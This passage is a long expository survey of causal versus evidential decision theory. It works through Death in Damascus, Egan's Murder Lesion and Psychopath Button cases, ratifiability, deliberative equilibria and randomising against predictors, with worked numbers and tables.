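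U(Aleppo) = 100p − 10

U(Damascus) = 100(1 − p)

With R at 0.9, the values change with his act credence as follows.

| q (he will stay) | p (Death is in Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 80 | 10 |

If he leans strongly towards staying, he thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so Aleppo looks much better. But as he comes to favour Aleppo, he starts to think Death is probably there, and Damascus looks better. The difference U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) is 160q − 90, so the two cities are equally attractive at q = 0.5625, where p = 0.55. Both values are a little above one half because the journey makes Aleppo less attractive.

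The EDT values do not depend on q. Given that he stays in Damascus, he has a 0.1 chance of survival, so staying is worth 10. Given that he goes, he has the same chance but pays for the trip, so going is worth 0. EDT therefore always recommends staying.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* works through a version of the Death in Damascus problem with a perfect predictor, where life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. A man who is 0.9 confident that he will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. The paper explains these values using interventions. An intervention changes one variable directly and alters only what is causally downstream of it. Death's location is not downstream of the man's choice, so when he considers what would happen if he fled, he keeps his current beliefs about where Death is. Because the predictor is perfect, those beliefs match his current beliefs about where he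 himself will be.

The paper concludes that he cannot rationally be certain of his act before deciding. If he were certain of going to Aleppo, CDT would rank staying higher, so he would either stay despite his certainty or do the act he himself ranked lower.

### Murder Lesion and Psychopath Button

In Death in Damascus, CDT's advice seems to keep changing. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, makes the more damaging charge that CDT gives definite but bad advice in similar cases. One of his examples is Murder Lesion, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred.

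1. Mary is more than 0.5 confident that if she were to shoot, she would hit. She has practised, the gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow.
2. On the supposition that she does shoot, she is less than 0.5 confident of this. A brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.
3. Shooting and hitting is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0.
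4. CDT uses her unconditional credence that she would hit, so it values shooting above 0 and recommends it.
5. It is irrational for Mary to shoot.
6. The correct theory of rational decision never recommends an irrational act.

It follows that CDT is not the correct theory.

Mary can satisfy both 1 and 2 only if she is far from sure that she will shoot. Egan notes that her credence in shooting must be below 0.5, which is slightly too strict. Let q now be that credence, and let a be her credence that she would hit, given that she shoots. Her unconditional credence that she would hit is at most qa + (1 − q), which can exceed 0.5 as long as q is below 0.5/(1 − a). If a is 0.25, q can be anything up to two thirds. But q always has a ceiling below 1, and much of the later dispute depends on that ceiling.

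Psychopath Button has the same structure with higher stakes. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths and thinks he probably isn't one. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. CDT apparently recommends pressing, because Paul's unconditional credence that he is a psychopath is low.

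Suppose that surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 10, dying −90, and not pressing the button 0. If s is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, pressing has a CDT value of 10 − 100s. Suppose also that this credence is 0.9 conditional on his pressing and 0.01 conditional on his not pressing. If he starts out only 0.05 confident that he will press, then s is 0.0545 and pressing has a CDT value of 4.55, but its EDT value is −80 because EDT uses the conditional credence of 0.9 in place of s.

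Egan admits that some people do not find shooting in Murder Lesion clearly irrational, but he reports that nearly everyone finds pressing the button irrational, and one good counterexample is enough for his argument. *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls of philosophers untrained in decision theory that strongly support the same verdict. This is weak evidence about what people think, but nobody in the debate seems to dispute that the intuition is common.

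The principle behind the verdicts is that it is irrational to choose an option that you confidently expect to cause a worse outcome than the alternative. Egan makes an exception for cases where an unlikely prize is large enough to justify the risk, and supports the principle with more extreme examples. If an infallible oracle tells someone that a rabid dog will bite her, she should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs would be pointless, since she knows that any attempt to avoid the bite will fail. A time traveller who wants to save a document from the library of Alexandria should smuggle it out before the fire, because she knows that the fire happened. Given her skill and equipment, she may still believe that she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire, and following a rule based only on this belief could lead her to make a doomed attempt. Egan thinks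 the problem is fatal to CDT but has no theory to replace it.

### The demand for full information

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, rejects both step 4 and step 5. On this account, CDT tells an agent how to evaluate her acts at each moment, using her credences at that moment. It does not follow that she should act on whatever evaluation she happens to start with. Joyce sets two conditions on acting:

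- **Full Information:** the evaluation must take in all the evidence available to her that bears on what her acts are likely to cause.
- **Belief in Rationality:** the evaluation must be compatible with her being highly confident that she will do an act that maximises expected utility.

Full Information covers evidence about what an agent is likely to do whenever that evidence bears on what her acts would cause. She can safely ignore this evidence in Newcomb's problem because it cannot change the ranking of her acts, but she has to consider it in Murder Lesion, where it can.

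Joyce supposes that 30% of people have the lesion. Of those, 70% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. The agent knows this and regards herself as a random member of the population, so she is 0.28 confident that she will shoot and 0.3 confident that she has the lesion. Shooting therefore has a CDT value of 10 − (20 × 0.3) = 4.

That value depends on her thinking that she probably won't shoot. Once she sees that shooting comes out ahead, and if she believes that she acts rationally, she has a reason to raise q above 0.28. But shooting is evidence of the lesion. Her credence that she has it is 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she refrains. If these two figures stay fixed, her credence in the lesion is 0.125 + 0.625q, and

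U(shoot) = 10 − 20(0.125 + 0.625q) = 7.5 − 12.5q

This gives the original 4 at q = 0.28, 1.25 at q = 0.5, and 0 at q = 0.6. If she is more than 0.6 confident that she will shoot, refraining is better. So shooting looks best at the start only because she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, and she cannot both trust that evaluation and expect to act on it.

The calculation above uses "free" updating, which holds fixed the agent's credence in the lesion given each act. Joyce also describes "constrained" updating, which holds fixed her credence in each act given the lesion or its absence. If only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, she reasons that a strong inclination to shoot does not make her an exception. Her act credence must then stay between 0.1 and 0.7, and the two acts are equally good at q = 0.4. Joyce leans towards the constrained method for Murder Lesion but has no principled argument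 against the free one.

For a predictor of stated reliability, the choice of updating method is easier. R is the agent's credence that the forecast is correct given her act. She can keep R fixed only by free updating, and the formula for p requires a fixed R. Suppose the man in Damascus starts with p and q both at 0.5 and uses constrained updating, which fixes at 0.9 his credence that he will be in the forecast city, given the forecast. When he becomes 0.9 confident of staying, p reaches 1, so he is certain that Death is right if he stays. With free updating, p would be 0.82 and R would still be 0.9.

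Full Information is a demanding requirement. Huttegger points out that real deliberation always takes time and effort, so a person may reasonably stop before she has used everything she knows. He accepts the requirement as an idealisation because he takes the debate between EDT and CDT to be about the best version of each theory.

### Whether the reply meets the intuition

The reply answers the six-step argument if CDT includes the two conditions. Joyce says causal decision theorists have always implicitly assumed them, but the formula for CDT value does not contain them, and some critics see them as an addition. Schwarz, discussing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, says a follower of CDT who faces the psychopath button should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether she is a psychopath. He notes that Ahmed presents this response as an alternative to CDT and argues that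 it is untenable.

Even if the conditions do belong to CDT, the reply does not explain the intuition about shooting. In Joyce's view, an agent who has considered everything and finds the two acts equally good may rationally do either, so Mary may shoot. With free updating she ends up 0.6 confident that she will, more inclined to shoot than not, although she is still 0.75 confident that she has the lesion, supposing she shoots. People who think that Mary should refrain do not usually mean that she should refrain only until she has thought harder, so Joyce is replacing their verdict with the verdict that she may do either.

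The verdict on Paul changes less. With the figures used earlier, pressing and not pressing are equally good when he is 0.1 confident that he is a psychopath, which happens when he is about 0.1 confident that he will press. He is then strongly inclined not to press, as most people think he should be, but on Joyce's account it is not a mistake if he does.

An agent at the point of balance does not violate Egan's principle, because while she is undecided she does not confidently expect either act to cause the worse outcome. She can foresee that if she settles on shooting, she will expect it to turn out badly, but also that if she settles on refraining, she will expect that shooting would have turned out well. Neither act is ratifiable, because each looks worse than the other once she supposes that she has decided on it. A rule against choosing what one will regret would therefore forbid both,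 and Joyce observes that Egan, who thinks she should refrain, has to reject such a rule.

A defender of the intuition could appeal to the size of the regrets instead. In the illustrative version of Psychopath Button, Paul expects to lose 80 by pressing if he supposes that he has decided to press, but expects to have missed a gain of only 9 if he supposes that he has decided not to. This fits the widespread feeling that he should not press. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent settled on shooting expects to lose 5 by it, while an agent settled on refraining expects to have missed a gain of 7.5. Comparing regrets would favour shooting there, which may partly explain why people are less sure about that case.

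*Egan and Agents* puts the complaint against CDT differently, as a failure to use causally relevant news. If Paul pressed the button, he would learn that he is probably a psychopath and therefore about to die, and it would be "ostrich-like" to ignore this. The reply uses only part of this news. Joyce's agent uses the evidence she already has about her leanings, but she does not assess each act with the further evidence she would gain by doing it. If she did, she would be following EDT.

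Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not already refute CDT, neither do Egan's. On this view, someone who can disregard the bad news that two-boxing brings should also be able to disregard the bad news that pressing brings. But a two-boxer who learns that she has taken both boxes still thinks that taking one would have left her $1,000 poorer, whereas Paul, if he learns that he has pressed, thinks that he would have been better off not pressing. His bad news concerns what his act causes, and causal decision theorists have always said that this is what matters. Their usual reason for ignoring bad news therefore does not cover his case, and they need something like Joyce's account of when to act.

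*Cheating Death in Damascus* finds the account odd even in the kind of case it is meant to handle, because an agent who follows it will sometimes pay to flee to Aleppo although she is sure to die there. When R is 0.9, the corresponding objection is that the account permits a journey that costs 10 and leaves the traveller with the same 0.1 chance of survival as staying.

### Whether a deliberating agent has act credences

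Joyce's reply requires the agent to have a credence that she will shoot and to revise it as she thinks. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn have denied that she can use any such credence. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn restates his 1977 principle that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is still choosing between. Levi's slogan for this principle was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn finds the principle, more or less explicitly, throughout decision theory except in Jeffrey's work.

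Spohn's reason is that the agent first forms an intention from her desires and her beliefs about the world, and only then can infer that she will probably carry it out. Because this inference depends on the intention, it cannot help form that intention, so a model that includes only what matters to the decision should leave the inference out.

Another common argument against credences about one's own acts appeals to betting. If we measure credences by the odds at which people will bet, act credences are hard to make sense of, because the bet gives one a reason to do the act. Suppose someone offers the man in Damascus a large prize if he stays, for a small stake. He may accept and then stay in order to win, however unlikely staying seemed to him before the offer, so his willingness to bet reveals little about his earlier confidence. This is a good reason not to measure act credences by bets,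 but it shows that there are no act credences only if a credence is just a willingness to bet, which many philosophers deny.

Joyce's account of deliberation contains an answer to the argument from intention. While the agent is deliberating, her act credences are predictions based on her motives. She notices that shooting currently looks better than her overall prospects, expects this to strengthen her motive to shoot, and expects to act on the motives she ends up with. She can notice all this before she forms any intention, and it matters to her decision because it is evidence about whether she has the lesion.

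The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz critically examined the arguments for the ban in 2002. Spohn calls this examination "most careful" and says his own attitude to the principle is a little more sophisticated than it used to be. The ban looks most plausible when it concerns certainty. Someone who is already certain what she will do has little left to deliberate about, and in Death in Damascus certainty leads to the difficulty described earlier. But a person can be 0.6 confident that she will take a job and still be deciding whether to take it.

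### If there is no q

If Levi and Spohn are right, q is undefined, so the agent cannot use the formula for p. She still has R and 1 − R, her credences in the forecast on the supposition of each act, but she cannot average them because the weights would be her credences in the acts, which she lacks.

Spohn replaces a single set of credences over acts and states with a separate set of credences about the states for each act. He also assumes that if an act has no influence on a state, the agent's credence in that state should be the same whichever act she considers. In Newcomb's problem, her credence that the million is in the box is therefore the same for both acts, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility. He says the predictor's impressive record does not enter into the calculation.

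That leaves open where the fixed credence comes from. Spohn endorses a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts with the beliefs of an outside observer, who can assign probabilities to everything, including the agent's acts. It then cuts every causal link leading into the act but keeps the others. In Death in Damascus, this makes p the observer's credence in the forecast. If the observer thinks that 60% of people in the man's position stay, then p is (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.58. So p still depends on q in the observer's beliefs, but the agent adopts the resulting p as a constant. Aleppo is then worth 48 and Damascus 42, so the man should go to Aleppo. If the observer's figure were 50%, he should stay.

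This gives CDT a definite recommendation in Death in Damascus, but leaves it open to Egan's counterexample. If the agent in Joyce's Murder Lesion adopts the observer's credence of 0.3 that she has the lesion and has no act credence to revise, the value of shooting stays at 4 throughout her deliberation. CDT then recommends shooting, as Egan said. A causal decision theorist who bans act credences needs another answer to the counterexample.

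Spohn's later view restores a link between choice and forecast in a different way. He adds the agent's decision to the model as a cause of her act, and suggests that the same decision may have influenced the predictor. On this view, her rationality committed her to one-boxing all along, and she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box, but concedes that it sounds strange for her to be committed without ever having considered the question. Neal objects that this conflicts with the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

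The ban also leaves the agent free to learn from her present state of mind. She can have a credence about whether she now feels drawn to Damascus without predicting what she will do. If Death's forecast depended on such inclinations, noticing the pull should raise her credence that Death is in Damascus, whether or not she has a credence that she will stay. The value of p can then change during deliberation without any q, and Aleppo can look better to her the more she is drawn to staying. However, she can no longer use the formula. She would have to know how strongly a felt inclination indicates the forecast, and she cannot learn that from the predictor's record for each act.

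## Ratifiable acts and equilibria of deliberation

If the man in Damascus has a credence about where he will be tomorrow, CDT's ranking of the two cities can change whenever he revises that credence. Once he settles on either city, the other looks better. Some state of credences would give him no reason to revise further, but decision theorists disagree about what that state is and what he may do when he reaches it.

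### Ratifiable acts

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. To state this exactly, let U(B | A) be the CDT value of act B, worked out with the credences she would have after deciding on act A:

U(B | A) = the sum, over all K, of Cr(K | A) × V(B & K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. This means that once the agent takes into account the evidence that A provides, she expects no other act to bring about a better outcome.

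In Newcomb's problem with R at 0.9, an agent who supposes that she has decided to take both boxes values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided to take one box, she values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. In Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If the man supposes that he will stay, staying is worth 10 and leaving 80. If he supposes that he will leave, leaving is worth 0 and staying 90.

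Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 to defend EDT. He separated deciding on an act from performing it, so that someone who has decided to take one box can still ask what it would mean if she took both. If the forecast tracked her decision, the act provides no further evidence once she has decided, and two-boxing has the higher expected value even by the EDT formula. Jeffrey later reported in *Decision* that the criterion "proved to break down in certain cases". This could happen if the predictor also foresees slips between decision and act, since the act would then still provide evidence.

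William Harper adapted the test to CDT. According to Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), Harper counts an option as ratifiable if, at the last moment for deliberation, it maximises expected utility on the condition that the agent carries it out. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) defends a related standard, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational agent never makes a decision she could have predicted she would regret. In this sense, she regrets a decision as soon as she has made it and another act looks better, whether or not the outcome is bad.

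### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms's model of deliberation explains how an agent's deliberation might settle even when no act is ratifiable. The agent starts with some act credence q, works out p from it, and compares her acts by CDT. She then becomes somewhat more confident, but not certain, that she will do the better one, works out p again, and repeats the comparison.

Many rules could govern the size of each change. Skyrms requires only that the rule "seek the good". *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* explains this using the status quo, which is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The rule must raise her credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, and must raise her total credence in those acts. With two acts, this means shifting q towards the better act.

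If the man in Damascus has credence q that he will stay, staying is better than leaving by 90 − 160q. Suppose he changes q in proportion to this difference, raising it when the difference is positive and lowering it when the difference is negative. Starting from 0.25, q then changes as follows.

| Change in q per point | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.418 | 0.464 | 0.496 |
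| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.522 |
| 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

With small changes he approaches q = 0.5625 from below. With larger ones he oscillates around it, by less each time. In the last row he oscillates forever. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* notes that continuous deliberation of this kind always converges in Death in Damascus, without oscillating, and that deliberation in separate steps converges if the changes shrink suitably over time. So CDT does not require the endless vacillation that people associate with the story, which comes from revising too abruptly.

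At q = 0.5625, p is 0.55 and both cities are worth 45. Neither is better than the status quo, so no rule that seeks the good changes q, and this is a deliberative equilibrium.

Arntzenius gives a general argument that an equilibrium of deliberation exists. An updating rule takes one set of credences and returns another. If there are finitely many acts and states and the rule is continuous, so that small differences in the input never cause jumps in the output, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of credences that the rule leaves unchanged. Arntzenius admits that the continuity condition excludes a predictor that pays only those who end up less than certain of what they will do, because its payments jump at certainty. He replies that no physical system with continuous dynamics could work that way.

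A decision problem may have several equilibria. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, a perfect predictor pays the agent 1 if it predicted act A and she does A, 2 if it predicted act B and she does B, and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable. If she starts more than two thirds confident that she will do A, deliberation makes her certain of A, and she receives the smaller prize. Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium with the highest available value. He treats step-by-step deliberation as a way to see that equilibria exist, since such an agent would never have had the wrong credences.

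### How the cost of the journey matters

Let the journey cost c instead of 10. The cities are equally good when 100p − c = 100(1 − p), which gives

p = (100 + c)/200

R does not appear here. The payoffs alone fix how confident the man must be that Death is in Damascus, and R then determines which q produces that confidence. Since p cannot rise above R, however sure he is that he will stay, he can be undecided at equilibrium only if (100 + c)/200 is less than R, that is, if

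c < 100(2R − 1)

With R at 0.9, the limit is 80.

| Cost of the journey | p | q | Value of each city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.5625 | 45 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 79 | 0.895 | 0.994 | 10.5 |

If the journey lowers the man's payoff by 80 or more, staying is ratifiable and deliberation ends in certainty that he will stay. If it lowers his payoff by 10, the same inequality implies that staying is ratifiable unless Death is right more than 55% of the time.

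### What kind of state the equilibrium is

The figure 0.5625 could be the probability with which the man acts, if he decides by tossing a biased coin or using some internal equivalent. Harper takes this approach, arguing that when the two cities are equally attractive, a 50-50 mixture of them is ratifiable even though neither city is. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) attributes a similar proposal to Arntzenius and the philosopher David Wallace, and quotes Wallace as saying that against a very good predictor "the optimal strategy is to choose at random".

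Arntzenius tentatively takes an agent's "mixed decision" to be just the set of credences in her acts with which rational deliberation leaves her, not a randomised act. He does not appeal to a chance device because people hardly ever have one to which they can hand over a choice, and someone who did would face a different problem, with infinitely many acts, one for each setting of the device. The resulting theory evaluates credences about acts but not the acts themselves, which Arntzenius calls "odd, to say the least".

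For Joyce, too, the equilibrium is a state of belief, but the agent goes on to act from it and may pick either act. The probability 0.5625 describes her expectation and does not constrain her choice. Skyrms, quoted by Plommer, speaks of "a state of indecision". If the equilibrium is only that, further thought stops helping once the agent reaches it, and she still has to choose.

### Plommer's objection to mixed decisions

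Plommer argues that a randomised act at the equilibrium probabilities is not ratifiable if the predictor foresees which act will finally result. The argument starts with a bet about two brothers you have adopted, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A friend proposes that if Tom is a cat, you bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you bet $100 that Tim is a cat. Each bet is fair on its own, so their average value is zero, but you are certain to lose. The average is the wrong measure because the event that selects your bet is correlated with the event that decides it.

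A randomised act against Death has the same structure, because the city that the coin selects is correlated with where Death is. Plommer shows that the value of a mixed act M, once the agent is sure that she will perform it, is the average of what each pure act is worth *given that very act*:

U(M | M) = q × U(stay | stay) + (1 − q) × U(leave | leave)

With the figures for Damascus, this is 0.5625 × 10 + 0.4375 × 0 = 5.625. Staying for certain and leaving for certain are each worth 45, so once the man has settled on the mixture, he prefers either city to it. The same holds for every mixture, as long as neither city is ratifiable and R applies to whichever act results. Paul does no better by randomising. In the version of Psychopath Button used earlier, dying is worth −90, and pressing is worth −80 given that Paul presses. A mixed act that presses with probability 0.1 is therefore worth about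 −8, while pressing and not pressing are each worth about 0.

The man's beliefs about what would happen if he stayed or left are easy to confuse with his belief about what will happen. At equilibrium he is 0.45 confident that he would survive if he stayed, and 0.55 confident that he would survive if he left. Yet he is only 0.1 confident that he will survive, because he thinks he will probably go wherever Death is. So 45 is the value he expects either city would bring, and 5.625 is the value he expects to get.

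One might reply that no coin could be correlated with whether Paul is a psychopath. Plommer answers that pressing the button because of how a coin landed would then be no evidence about Paul, but the example stipulates that pressing is evidence. He accepts that mixed acts are ratifiable if the predictor foresees only the probabilities that the agent chooses, so the objection depends on what predictors can foresee about an agent who randomises.

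Arntzenius has a better reply. If the equilibrium is a state of belief rather than an option, it does not matter that it would be a poor option. Plommer largely agrees. Like Joyce, he thinks the equilibrium credences are correct because an agent who believes she maximises utility should not expect to do an act she ranks lower. But there is still a problem with carrying out a decision. If Paul sees his hand moving towards the button, he should become more confident that he will press it, and any confidence above the equilibrium level makes refraining better. Paul must either keep his credences unchanged until it is too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or go through with an act he now thinks is a mistake.

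### The man who cannot commit himself

Meacham's (2009) *Binding and Its Consequences* describes a case in which this difficulty lasts for hours. The man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, tired, thirsty and an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and if he is still outside a city, jackals will give him a worse death than the one he is avoiding. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is there, so he follows CDT and turns round. He walks back and forth for four hours, then heads for the nearer city.

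If the man could bind himself to a course of action, he would pick a city and walk there. Some defenders of standard decision theory therefore blame his inability to do this rather than the theory. Meacham disagrees, because adding an option to bind oneself creates a different problem, and doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. He makes the same complaint about adding mixed acts, such as choosing a city by coin toss. If Death cannot foresee the toss, the man's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to one half, so the added option changes the problem substantially. The theory could be excused if no rule could help an agent who cannot bind himself, but the man never goes back and forth under EDT or Meacham's "committal" rule. The committal rule prescribes whatever the best overall plan would prescribe, as judged by the agent's initial credences.

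Gibbard and Harper had already replied to the charge of instability that "the strangeness lies in the cases". That seems fair for the original story, in which the man ends up in one city or the other and loses nothing by wavering, but it is less convincing when wavering wastes four hours. The calculation about cost also applies to the walk, which can limit his wavering. At the gates of Aleppo, certain that he is about to go in, he values Aleppo at 10 and Damascus at 90 minus the cost of walking there. He turns back only if that cost is below 80.

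Another reply draws on Schwarz, who describes binding oneself in Newcomb's problem as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of deciding. On this view, the man's wish that he had bound himself does not show what he should do if he is still free to choose. This blocks the committal rule's step from a good plan to a good act. It also blocks the excuse that Meacham attacks, since defenders of CDT must then justify what it recommends to the man who is still free. Meacham concedes that rules like his own have unwelcome results elsewhere. An alcoholic's best plan may be to visit a bar and not drink, and the rule then recommends going to the bar even if she expects to drink.

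### Weirich's rule

Weirich wants a rule that selects one act in Damascus without adding new options. He calls an act *opposed* if, supposing the agent does it, some alternative has higher expected utility, and no path leads from that alternative back to the act. A path is a series of acts in which each is at least as good as the one before it, supposing the agent does the earlier one. The agent discards opposed acts and, from the rest, takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it.

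Weirich's rule recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing opposes one-boxing there because it looks better to a one-boxer, while nothing looks better to a two-boxer. In Damascus, each city looks better to the man if he supposes he will choose the other, so neither choice is opposed. Staying is worth 10 given that he stays and leaving is worth 0 given that he leaves, so he should stay. By the same reasoning, Mary should not shoot and Paul should not press the button. The rule agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and with the common intuition about Egan's cases, as few other proposals do.

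The rule can also override ratifiability. In Skyrms's Shell Game, when the predictor foresees the agent's choice, the only ratifiable act brings 1 and an unratifiable act brings 20. Weirich recommends the act that brings 20, but acknowledges that Eells had the opposite intuition about a similar case.

A small change to Newcomb's problem exposes a weakness in Weirich's rule. Suppose the predictor is perfect and a sponsor promises $1,001 to anyone who takes one box and finds it empty. Nobody will ever collect this money. But if the agent supposes that she takes both boxes, she now thinks that one box would have brought her $1 more. That creates a path back to one-boxing, so one-boxing is no longer opposed. Weirich's rule then recommends it, because a foreseen one-boxer receives a million. Had the sponsor promised $999, the rule would have recommended two-boxing. The extra $2 barely affects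 an agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way. With $1,001 promised, she ends up about 0.001 confident that she will take one box.

Weirich could answer that when every switch to a better act leads back to the original act, the search for a causally better act is futile, and the agent may reasonably consider her prospects as a whole. But under the rule, an advantage of $1 in one direction cancels an advantage of $1,000 in the other, and it is hard to see why a causal decision theorist should accept that.

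### Indifference in Egan's cases

Someone who adopts Joyce's account must say that Mary may shoot and Paul may press the button. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* attributes the contrary intuition to stopping after one step of deliberation. Once Mary sees that shooting looks better, her preference for it suggests that she has the lesion, and refraining is then the better choice under CDT. On this diagnosis, Egan takes CDT's earlier advice and applies it to a decision Mary makes later, with different beliefs. This is a good answer to the charge that CDT requires her to shoot regardless of what she comes to believe, but it does not explain why people stop after one step, when a further step would make shooting attractive again.

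The indifference is also unusual because a small reward for one act does not end it. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, the offer of a biscuit with the coffee should make you choose coffee. But if Paul is offered a reward worth 1 for pressing the button, pressing looks slightly better at first, so he becomes more confident that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath. He is indifferent again once his credence in pressing has risen from about 0.10 to 0.11. His acts have equal value because his credences have adjusted to make them equal, and his credences will adjust again to offset any modest change in the payoffs.

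This makes the permission to do either act harder to accept. If the journey to Aleppo costs 79, the man at equilibrium is 0.994 confident that he will stay. Yet both cities have the same CDT value, so Joyce's account allows him to pay 79 for a journey that doesn't improve his chances. Arntzenius doesn't have to call the journey permissible, because he evaluates only the man's credence of 0.006 that he will make it, which seems reasonable. But he then cannot criticize the man for going. The equilibrium is more convincing as an account of what these agents should believe than of what they may do.

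### Holding the prediction fixed, or letting it vary

Deliberative equilibrium resembles the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Suppose Death is a player who wants only to be in the same city as the man. In the Nash equilibrium, Death chooses Damascus with probability 0.55, which makes the man indifferent, and the man stays with probability 0.5, which makes Death indifferent. Death's probability matches the p of deliberative equilibrium, but the man's is 0.5 instead of 0.5625 because Death's interests, rather than the record, now determine it.

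Arntzenius, following Skyrms, states that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide if all players start with the same credences, know one another's updating rules, and regard their acts as uncorrelated. An agent who trusts a predictor's record does not meet the last condition.

In Newcomb's problem, the two ideas both lead to two-boxing. With the forecast held fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so a predictor that aims to be right forecasts two-boxing, and the player receives $1,000. Deliberation also ends at q = 0, where an agent who takes R to be 0.9 has confidence 0.1 that the million is there.

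*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) drops the assumption that the forecast stays fixed. Its players believe that if they acted differently, earlier players would have anticipated it and acted differently too. The theory covers finite games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. Every such game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for all players.

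In their assurance game, the outcome depends on whether Mary treats Peter's trust as a settled fact. Peter can end the game, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. If Mary treats his trust as settled, she cheats, and Peter, who expects this, ends the game. If she instead thinks that Peter would have foreseen her cheating and never trusted her, she concludes that cheating could not get her the 2. She therefore cooperates, and both receive 1.

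Newcomb's problem falls outside this class of games because the player cannot see what the predictor did. Fourny and colleagues nevertheless use it to distinguish the two ways of reasoning, and a player who reasons in their way takes one box. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the idea to games in which players choose without seeing one another's moves. The extension excludes ties and randomised strategies, and each game has either one equilibrium or none.

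Fourny and colleagues hold that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but start from different assumptions. They do not claim that a choice causally influences the past. A causal decision theorist will answer that the setup rules out their assumption that the forecast would have been correct whatever the player chose. The contents of the boxes are already settled, so "if I took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" is false whenever the million is there. A perfect record shows that the forecast is correct, but it takes a further argument to show that it would still have been correct if the player had chosen otherwise.

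With a perfect predictor, a player in either equilibrium is certain that the forecast matches her act, but the two players disagree about what the other act would have brought. The two-boxer expects $1,000 and thinks she would have got nothing by taking one box, while the one-boxer expects $1,000,000 and thinks she would have got $1,000 by taking both.

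## Randomising against a predictor of known reliability

An agent who finds both acts equally good might adopt a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each act and lets a random process settle which one she does. The man in Damascus could do this by writing "stay" on some slips of paper and "leave" on others, then drawing one from a hat. But if Death cannot foresee which slip he will draw, Death cannot predict where he will go with 90% reliability.

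### Why an unforeseeable outcome conflicts with R

Let q be the probability that the man stays and p his credence that Death forecast Damascus. If the draw has no connection with the forecast, his act and the forecast are independent, and the chance that Death is right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At the deliberative equilibrium for Damascus, q is 0.5625 and p is 0.55. If the man treats the draw as independent of the forecast, the probability that Death is right is 0.309 + 0.197, or about 0.506, so he should be 0.494 confident of surviving. But he calculated p and q by assuming that Death is right with probability 0.9, which means he should be only 0.1 confident of surviving. He therefore contradicts himself if he also assumes independence.

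Changing the number of slips does not help. Neal works out which values of p and q are compatible with a given R when the act and the forecast are independent. Setting the expression above equal to R and rearranging gives

(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) = (R − 1/2)/2

If R is above one half, the right-hand side is positive, so p and q lie on the same side of one half. Neither bracket can be larger than 1/2 in size, so each must be at least R − 1/2 in size for the product to be large enough. Therefore p and q are either both at least R or both at most 1 − R.

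If an agent stays with probability 0.7 and nobody can foresee the draw, even the best forecast is right only 70% of the time. A predictor can therefore be right about her 90% of the time only if she chooses one act with probability at least 0.9.

In Death in Damascus, the value of p at which the two cities are equally good reaches R only if the journey is burdensome enough to make staying ratifiable, in which case the man doesn't need to randomise. So whenever neither city is ratifiable, choosing by an independent random draw with that value of p is inconsistent with the predictor having reliability R.

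### Neal's weaker condition

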